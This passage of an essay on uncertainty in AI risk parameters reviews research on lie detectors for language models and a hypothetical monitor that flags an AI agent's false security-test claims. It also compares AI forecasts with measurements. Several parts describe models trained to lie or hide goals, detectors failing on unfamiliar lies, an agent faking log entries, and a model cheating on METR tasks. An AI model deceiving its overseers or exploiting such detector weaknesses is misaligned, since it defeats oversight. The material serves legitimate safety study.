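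The detectors that don't read reasoning did much worse on these lies. The last column of the table shows their median balanced accuracies converted to detection rates, assuming each detector flagged exactly 1 percent of the honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained | Implied detection rate, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 | 71% → 5% |
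| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 | 63% → 31% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 | 71% → 1% |

The conversion is *d* = 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1 + *f*. For the Did-You-Lie probe on trained lies it gives 31 percent, almost exactly the analyst's guess, and she might be tempted to cite it. But the 1 percent is an assumption. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds so that each detector flagged 1 percent of ordinary chatbot answers. The honest answers in the test were different, since many of them were replies to questions about the model's own secrets, such as whether it knew the user's age. If the probe flagged 10 percent of those, it caught 40 percent of the lies. The AUROC suggests that this may be closer to the truth. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65 catches about 43 percent of lies and flags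 about 13 percent of honest answers. (Both figures are medians over several organisms, so this is only a rough check.)

Training isn't the only reason for the drop. Cooney and colleagues also instructed an ordinary model to know the user's gender and deny it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored near chance on that model too, so they seem unable to detect this sort of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so training probably did cause its drop.

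The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is partly an artefact of the team's filtering, which removed any exchange in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The remaining lies therefore had the evidence written out in the text that the judge reads. The team also set the judge's cut-off, a grade of 8, by rule of thumb. A balanced accuracy of 0.82 could mean that the judge detects 65 percent of lies with a 1 percent false positive rate, or 84 percent with a 20 percent false positive rate.

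Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors might be useful as one tool among several in an audit. A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in the same kind of setting in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts containing many sorts of falsehood. In one test, two model organisms denied having a certain hidden goal, and one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, so the text did not show which one was lying. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

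That result covers only one pair of organisms, but it suggests that the earlier figures reflect the probes people used then more than any limit on what probes can do. A modeller who had copied the 31 percent into a risk model would already need to revisit it. False alarms remain a problem. If the company's monitor performed this well, each year it would catch 19 of the 20 false claims but also flag about 600 honest reports. Only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct, the same as before.

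### Lies unlike those in training

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is a collection of labelled answers for testing whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the instructed-deception part, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and separate instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. An answer counts as a lie if the model is told to deceive and gives the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Other parts use models that have learned to keep a secret, or pressure a model by implying that the user will do harm with a correct answer. According to Cooney and colleagues, both Apollo-type and unrelated-questions detectors scored near chance in many of these settings.

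One possible explanation is that the detectors had learned from the wrong examples, such as lies that researchers wrote and the model only repeated. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026, Anthropic's alignment blog) tested this with lies that models produced themselves. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the lie types, and tested them on the other half.

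The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but was 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. By the bell-curve conversion, a detector that catches half of the familiar lies at a 1 percent false positive rate would catch only 6 to 8 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Adding more varied training data didn't help. The training carried over to lies that looked similar on the surface. Training on one kind of lie in which a model denies having an ability helped the detectors recognise a model deliberately playing bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

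A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without any such training when the team asked it about the lies. So most of these lies can be detected, and the failure to generalise comes from this way of training detectors. In at least one of the 12 settings, however, the lying model's instructions openly tell it to lie, so any judge that can see them can easily detect the lie.

A detector's false positive rate can also rise on new material even if its detection rate stays the same. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compares how many honest answers different probes flagged when each was set to catch 90 percent of lies. Probes trained on the same kind of conversation as the test flagged 0.3 percent of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9 percent from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged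 3.7 to 14 percent for Llama and 43 to 67 percent for Qwen. At 43 percent, the company would have to investigate about 8,600 reports a year, and it would presumably switch the monitor off. The researchers needed labelled lies from the test material to keep detection at 90 percent. Without such labels, the company would see that the monitor flagged far too much, but it couldn't tell how many lies the monitor missed.

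An average detection rate can hide a detector's complete failure on one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* separates prompted lies, which the models told after an added instruction, from spontaneous lies, which they told without one. The detector could tell prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but could barely do so for spontaneous lies. Only 9 percent of the smaller model's deceptive answers (271 of 2,979) were spontaneous. With that mixture, a detector that caught 99 percent of prompted lies and 1 percent of spontaneous ones would have an overall detection rate of 90 percent. Someone modelling the risk from an agent that lies without being told to would need the 1 percent detection rate.

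### Deciding which answers are lies

All of these rates depend on the answers being labelled correctly, which is difficult. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled an answer a lie if it contradicted what the model had said under neutral conditions. They then had another language model, GPT-5, review these provisional labels with the background information, and about a quarter of them changed. The share was 46 percent in a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when it is presented as their own.

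Liars' Bench has a similar problem. One of its settings asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly in a harmless context. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers marked correct, and it disagreed with them in 34 percent of the cases labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled as honest. The checker also makes mistakes, but if it were always right, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the cases labelled as lies.

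Wrong labels can account for much of a low detection rate. Suppose a quarter of the answers labeled as lies in a test are really honest, and the detector correctly flags almost none of those. If it catches 40 percent of the real lies, the test will show a detection rate of about 30 percent.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples that they can confidently call deceptive or honest, which they need to test a detector. The paper treats this as a deeper problem than careless labelling. It is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something.

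One reason is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, with no idea what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes sensibly with it.

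Role-play also makes deception harder to measure. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face professionally calm. MASK would count the denial as dishonest, although Gemini seems to have treated the exchange as fiction.

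Instructions may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. If the instruction changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, not a lie. By contrast, when they gave Gemini a MASK role and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

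They consider five ways round these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete:

- Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. These are easier to produce, but somebody still has to establish what the model believes.
- They can take labels from the chain of thought. This works when a model writes down that it intends to deceive, but it labels every deception that the model doesn't write down as honest.
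- They can train a known belief into a model, but then they have to check that the training worked, which is as hard as checking any other belief.
- They can study deception that arises naturally, especially in agents, whose actions are evidence of what they believe. Natural cases have more competing explanations.
- They can hope that a detector that works on simple lies will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can show that it has happened without the missing examples.

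The problem of inferring beliefs from behaviour underlies all five. If someone knows what an animal wants and sees what it does, they can often work out what it believes. A hungry dog that goes to the wrong cupboard probably thinks the food is there. People are unsure what a language model wants as well as what it believes, and in an ordinary conversation its only behaviour is to make more statements.

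The company is in a better position than this suggests. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues distinguish falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript, which anyone can label by reading it, from falsehoods that require knowledge of the model to label, such as whether it has a hidden goal. A false claim to have run a security test is of the first kind if the log shows that the agent skipped the test, so the analyst can collect trustworthy examples without a theory of what the agent believes or wants. A modeller who needs the detection rate for an AI system that hides its goals from its makers would need such a theory to collect trustworthy examples.

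Measuring how often hidden goals are detected is also circular, a problem that Smith and colleagues point out and Cooney and colleagues develop. To prove that a model organism is lying, its makers have to show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that at least one method has already exposed. The resulting detection rate is likely to be too high for lies in general, and nobody can say by how much, because that depends on lies nobody has found.

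### Sampling error and transfer error

Even with perfect labels, 30 catches out of 100 wouldn't show that the true rate was exactly 30 percent. Another 100 lies of the same kind might have given 25 or 36. A standard way to turn the count into a range is Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of lies in the test and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent range:

range = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

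| Result | Observed rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 caught of 10 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
| 30 caught of 100 | 30% | 22 to 40% |
| 300 caught of 1,000 | 30% | 27 to 33% |

The checks behind the headline figures often use small samples. Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-5 to settle their labels, and it agreed with their human annotator on 8 of 10 factual lies. The 95 percent range for that agreement rate is 49 to 94 percent.

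The formula assumes that the lies are independent, but lies from the same source often aren't. In Cooney and colleagues' prompted test, roughly half of the 5,000 or so answers are responses to instructions to lie. These came from only 64 instructions, so each accounts for about 39 lies. If one lie from a given instruction is easy to detect, the others probably are too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation within a group. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 2,500 lies carry about as much information as 520 independent ones. The problem is more extreme for the trained lies. However many questions the team asked, the answers came from only seven kinds of hidden behaviour, on two closely related models.

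Sampling error also matters when a test finds no failures. Suppose the monitor catches all 100 of the analyst's planted lies. If its true miss rate were *q*, the chance of this would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *q* is about 3 percent. So she can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 3 percent. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit after *n* independent trials with no failures is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The rule works well when *n* is above 30 or so, but for 10 trials it gives 30 percent, while the exact limit is 26 percent.

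Even if the monitor catches all 100 lies, the expected annual loss in the company's model could therefore be as high as $30,000. The analyst would need about 300 catches in a row to claim a 99 percent detection rate. The same rule applies to false alarms. If the monitor flags none of 100 honest reports, its false positive rate could still be 3 percent, which would mean 600 false alarms a year.

None of these ranges allow for transfer error, the difference between the detection rate on the lies in the test and the rate on the lies in the risk model. A bigger test reduces sampling error but not transfer error. With 2,500 independent lies, a detection rate of 63 percent has a sampling range of about two percentage points either side. When Cooney and colleagues moved from prompted to trained lies, the Did-You-Lie probe's implied detection rate fell by 32 points. A modeller who had used the prompted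 result to estimate detection of trained lies would have been wrong by about 16 times the sampling margin.

The analyst could avoid transfer error by testing the monitor on the agent's own lies. To find them, someone would have to check reports against the logs, including those the monitor hadn't flagged. At one lie per 1,000 reports, collecting 100 lies would mean checking 100,000 reports, which is five years' worth, and by then the company will probably have replaced the agent.

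## What happened when guesses were compared with measurements

Collecting enough of an AI agent's own lies to test a monitor could take years, and many other parameters are at least as hard to measure. But for a few AI parameters, someone wrote down a guess before anyone measured the value. Most of these guesses were single numbers without ranges, so comparing them with the measurements shows how far off they were and in which direction, but not how often a 90 percent range would have contained the true value.

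### Programmers and AI tools

Anyone who models how quickly AI could speed up its own development needs to know how much AI tools speed up programmers. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measured this in early 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task.

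The developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent. After reading a detailed description of the study, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39 percent and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 39 percent longer.

These errors are small when expressed as factors. The developers expected tasks to take 0.76 times as long with AI as without, but the measured figure was 1.19, so they were off by a factor of 1.6. The outside experts were off by a factor of 1.9. Either would be an excellent order-of-magnitude guess, but both groups predicted a speedup and the measurement showed a slowdown. Someone deciding whether to buy the tools to save time needs to know which to expect.

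Using the tools didn't correct the developers' mistake. After the study, they still thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, so an expert elicitation that consulted people who had just used the tools would have collected nearly the same wrong number. METR (2026) warns in its introduction to a later survey on AI and productivity that respondents have trouble answering complicated numerical questions accurately.

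The developers could compare tasks fairly well but were wrong about the average, which is what a risk model would use. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

Other experiments found that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues cite one in which it cut the time to write a simple web server by 56 percent. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated a saving of about 21 percent, with a wide range. The outside experts' guess of 38 or 39 percent lies between those two results, so it may have been decent for programming in general, even though it was bad for people who already knew their own code extremely well. Becker and colleagues think this familiarity is one reason AI didn't help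 them.

The measured effect also changed over time. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened the returning developers' tasks by 18 percent, with a range from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with a range from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. The original forecast of a 24 percent saving, which was wrong in early 2025, falls within the range for the returning developers.

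METR considers the new data unreliable, however. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other people declined to take part. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Since the missing tasks are probably the ones where AI saves the most time, METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates. The published ranges account for chance variation among the tasks developers submitted, but not for the tasks they held back.

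### Novices in a biology laboratory

A common worry is that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles.

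Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, as did 4 of the 77 with AI. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues had also needed their own guesses to decide how many people to recruit.

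| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for the AI group was five times too high. Chance can't explain this, because Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent range of 2 to 13 percent for 4 successes out of 77. The range for the internet-only group is 3 to 14 percent, which includes the forecast of 12 percent.

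The trial showed that forecasters had badly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but it hardly tested their views on how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of success. Hong and colleagues' 95 percent range for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table.

The team combined results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. The virologists, whose guesses about the success rates were the least accurate, implied a ratio of 1.33. This could easily be luck, since the range is wide and a ratio of two medians isn't anybody's actual forecast. Still, the accuracy of the virologists' guesses depends on which parameter a modeller needs. Their figure for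 the probability that a novice with AI succeeds was nearly eight times too high, but their figure for the factor by which AI raises that probability was the closest guess available.

The guesses used to plan the study also weakened its measurement. Hong and colleagues chose a sample large enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. They later calculated that, with so few successes in either group, the study had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

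They overestimated the difficulty of growing cells, however, because people usually learn the technique from a mentor. In the internet-only group, 55 percent managed it, as did 69 percent of the group with AI.

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked them to predict the outcome of a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6 to 7.5 percent. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly 5 successes falls in that range, and the chance of getting it would be about 18 percent even if the true rate were exactly 7 percent. The forecasters had seen the same result and each other's predictions, so their agreement is unsurprising. The spread of their answers would be far too narrow for a modeller to use as an uncertainty range.

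### How fast algorithms improve

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI might match human abilities. Her model, known as Biological Anchors, used comparisons with brains and evolution to guess how much computation such an AI would need. It then calculated when developers could afford that much, with a central estimate in the 2050s. Most forecasters now expect such an AI sooner. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to one parameter.

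Developers can get more out of training either by using more computation or by finding algorithms that need less of it. The model combines the two as "effective compute":

growth in effective compute = growth in actual computation × algorithmic progress

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model with data and projections from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's figure was 10.7-fold. She was close on how much companies would spend, but she had put algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year (a factor of 1.3), while Epoch put it at about 200 percent (a factor of 3.0).

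That is an error of 2.3 times for a single year, but errors in a growth rate compound, so the gap is 65-fold after five years and more than 4,000-fold after ten. A growth rate that is right only to within a factor of ten is useless for forecasting decades ahead.

Cotra's main source for this parameter was a study by Hernandez and Brown of image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. They found that the computation needed to match a well-known classifier from 2012 had halved about every 16 months, or progress of 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for advanced AI, partly because researchers can aim directly at a fixed test but not at a system that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment increased her error, but her estimate would have been far too low without it. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and the image classifier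 figure for the rest. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching the 2012 classifier was an easy one.

Cotra said she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, less than on any other main part of the model, but the model used a single value for it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs like this one as fixed. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

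Crox also put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, and the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date matches what many people now expect, but nobody knows whether it is right, and the comparison with data covers only the growth rates.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that a better figure for algorithmic progress would have fixed the forecast. The commenter thinks social pressure had largely settled the answer beforehand, and that a higher figure would have led to changes in other parameters until the result sounded reasonable again. This can't be checked for Cotra's model. But if modellers generally work this way, the errors in a model's parameters aren't independent, because the modeller chooses each value to help produce a believable answer.

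### Forecasts of AI test scores

Narayanan and Kapoor took their extinction forecasts from a 2022 tournament that also included more than a hundred other questions, many about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that occurred.

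| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500, but these would be the chances of all four happening only if the results were independent. A more capable model tends to do better on every test. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace of AI would therefore have missed all four, so the misses are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones.

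The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So the forecasters weren't simply cautious about new technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. A modeller who has past data on a parameter could use such a rule as a quick check on an expert's guess.

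Later surveys by the institute suggest that experts still underestimate how well AI will do on tests. In late 2025 it asked a panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 5 of them, and the 2026 forecast was equivalent to solving about 2.

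The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can do by how long they take a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts could still be right, but only if the best figure barely improves in the remaining seven months.

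People who followed AI closely did better. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the outcomes.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
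| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate, though too high for SWE-bench Verified. The choice of panel therefore partly determines whether forecasts are too high or too low. The respondents' forecasts were less accurate for effects on the wider world. Revenue was 1.9 times their estimate, and public concern was less than a third of the level they predicted.

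They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Yet the people who forecast the laboratory trial's results expected AI to help far more than it did. Both questions concern biological uplift, but the first depends on a company's judgment of what its model can do, and the second on whether novices can keep cells alive. A modeller who used the error in one forecast to predict the error in the other could get even its direction wrong.

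### Measurements that disagree with each other

Comparing a guess with a measurement only makes sense if the measurement is stable, and several of the best-known measurements aren't. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Over three years, those rates would reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end. Crox's assessment of Cotra used a value from the bottom of this range, so Cotra's error may have been even larger than it looks.

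According to Epoch AI, if algorithms improve very quickly, leading companies could build human-level AI with far less computation than today's software would need. It adds that if others can also copy the improvements easily, a model good enough to help novices with bioweapons might soon be cheap enough for them to train. A risk model that relies on controlling access to large computers would produce very different results for a 3-fold and a 60-fold improvement.

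METR's time horizon has a similar problem. In January 2026 METR calculated that the horizon for a 50 percent success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. If growth continued at the slower of the two January rates, the horizon would be 13 times as long in two years, compared with nearly 300 times as long at the faster rate. The uncertainty range around either doubling time does not account for uncertainty about which starting year is right.

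The scoring method can change the result even more. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, although the model and the tests were the same. METR did not consider these figures robust.

These gaps come from choices about the task, the period or the scoring, so more data of the same kind wouldn't close them. The same is true of the transfer error between prompted and trained lies. The modeller needs to know how much the answer would change if an equally competent team had chosen differently.

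### Which parameters people measure

People measure the parameters that are quick, affordable and safe to measure. An experimenter can time a programmer or count surviving cells, but nobody can run a hundred trials of an AI system escaping from its makers. The parameters whose guesses have been checked are therefore an unrepresentative sample of those in risk models, and are probably easier to guess. METR's outside experts knew the design of the study they were forecasting, and the laboratory forecasters knew exactly which three tasks counted as success. Someone guessing the probability that an AI agent will switch off its monitor doesn't have such a precise definition, or any past figures to extrapolate from.

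People are also more likely to report large errors than accurate guesses. METR's first experiment attracted attention because the result was surprising, and Cotra's model got a retrospective because its main forecast seemed to have failed. The tournament and the AI Digest survey are less prone to this bias, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported the good forecasts along with the bad. If we counted only those two, guesses about AI would look considerably more reliable, at least on benchmarks.

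The two biases work in opposite directions, and no one knows which is bigger. There are also few cases, and even fewer independent ones, because many of the benchmark errors probably have a common cause. It would be a mistake to apply their average error to other guesses.

These comparisons are still useful for checking whether a range is wide enough. The analyst with the company's monitor guessed a detection rate of 30 percent, with a range of 10 to 60. If her guess were too high by the same factor as the median forecast for the laboratory's AI group, the true rate would be about 6 percent, which is below her range, and the expected annual loss would be about $940,000 instead of $700,000. She has no good reason to assume that her error would be in that direction. People overestimated how much AI would help programmers and novices, but they underestimated its scores on most tests. Her monitor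 is also an AI system facing another AI system, and both are improving.

Testing the monitor on planted lies might take a week and would show how often it catches them. The company's model also assumes that one in ten false claims that get past both the monitor and the reviewer leads to a break-in. This is harder to measure because, if the rest of the model is right, there are only about seven such claims a year. After five years the company might have seen 3 break-ins from 35 claims, and the 95 percent range for the share that lead to break-ins would still run from 3 to 22 percent.

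## Setting an uncertainty range

The analyst set her range of 10 to 60 percent for her monitor before she had any data. If she then plants 100 false claims about security tests in the AI agent's reports and the monitor catches 30, she needs a new 90 percent range. That range has to allow for every way 30 out of 100 could differ from the detection rate that the company's risk model requires.

### A width for each source of error

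She first lists the sources of error. Her count has sampling error, and applying a result from lies she wrote to the agent's own lies adds more. The risk model covers next year, and the company may replace the agent or adjust the monitor before then. She may also have measured the wrong thing, because she counted explicit false claims, and some break-ins could follow from reports that leave out the skipped test.

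Next she gives each source a width. She works in odds because a range in percentage points can go below zero, as 30 plus or minus 40 does. A detection rate of 30 percent is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. For each source she writes down a factor. If that source were the only one, she would expect the true odds to be within that factor of the estimate, above or below, nine times in ten.

| Source of error | Factor on the odds | Basis |
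|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.43 | Wilson's formula (90 percent range of 23 to 38%) |
| Transfer to the agent's own lies | 4 | Experiments on other detectors |
| Change over the year | 2 | Guess |
| Wrong definition | 2 | Guess |

If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, the factors combine like this:

combined factor = exp(√((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …))

The result is 5.7. Dividing 0.43 by 5.7 gives odds of 0.076, and multiplying them gives odds of 2.4, so the range is 7 to 71 percent. The expected annual loss is $930,000 at the low end of that range and $290,000 at the high end.

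Nearly all the width of her range comes from transfer. Testing an unlimited number of planted claims would remove the sampling error, but the range would still be 7 to 70 percent. Her factor of 4 for transfer is a judgment. When Cooney and colleagues moved three probes from prompted lies to trained ones, the odds implied by the detection rate fell by a factor of just under 4 for one probe and by more than 40 for the other two. She has used the smallest of the three drops. With a factor of 40, her range would be 1 to 95 percent.

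Assuming that the errors are independent is also favourable. A new agent might both tell lies unlike hers and prefer leaving things out to making false claims, and that one event would cause three of the errors together. If all four errors reached their limits in the same direction, the factors would multiply to about 23, and the range would be 2 to 91 percent.

The definition is the easiest part to fix. She can state that her parameter covers only explicit false claims, and give omissions their own step in the risk model, with their own rate. The company will be just as uncertain about omissions, but that uncertainty will no longer be included in a number that appears to measure something else.

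### What would put the truth outside

A 90 percent range leaves a 5 percent chance on each side. To check this, the analyst can imagine that a year has passed and the true rate has turned out to be 2 percent, then try to explain how that happened. The agent may have begun writing fake log entries to support its false claims. Or the reviewers may have gotten tired of opening dozens of false alarms for every real lie, and somebody may have raised the monitor's threshold.

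The second story is quite believable. If she gives it a 10 percent chance of pushing the rate below 7 percent, that alone is twice the probability she left for everything below her range, so she has to lower the bottom of the range, perhaps to 2 percent.

She repeats this for the upper end. The agent's lies might be clumsier than hers, and the monitor might catch 80 percent of them. If she gives this only a 3 percent chance and can't think of another reason the rate would exceed 71 percent, she can keep 71 percent as the upper end. The final range of 2 to 71 percent doesn't need to be symmetrical around 30 percent, and it isn't, even on the odds scale.

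### How often ranges miss

Most people who set a range do much less than this, and their ranges usually turn out too narrow. In 1969 Alpert and Raiffa studied how well untrained people could put probability ranges on unknown quantities, and reported the results in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. One test used 50 percent ranges, which should contain the true value half the time. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes their finding that twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside, so the ranges contained the true value only about 33 percent of the time.

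The more confidence people claimed for a range, the worse it did relative to that claim. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the experiments up to that time. When people gave 98 percent ranges, 20 to 50 percent of the true values fell outside them, instead of 2 percent. The review described this bias as nearly universal.

They also warned about a weakness in many experiments on confidence. If researchers ask many people only a few questions, and some of those questions happen to be misleading (such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia), nearly everybody will look overconfident. Asking a large number of questions gives some protection against this.

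Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight, at a stated level of confidence. The ranges contained the true value less often than they should have, partly because people set the widths inconsistently. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and somebody makes half of her 90 percent ranges 50 percent too narrow and the rest 50 percent too wide. The average width is right, but only 79 percent of her ranges contain the true value, because the narrow ranges lose more hits than the wide ones gain.

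The main cause, though, was that the ranges were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, a 90 percent range cut to 40 percent of its proper width would contain the truth 49 percent of the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report a similar figure in a paper with the same main title, finding that people's 90 percent ranges typically contain the truth about 50 percent of the time.

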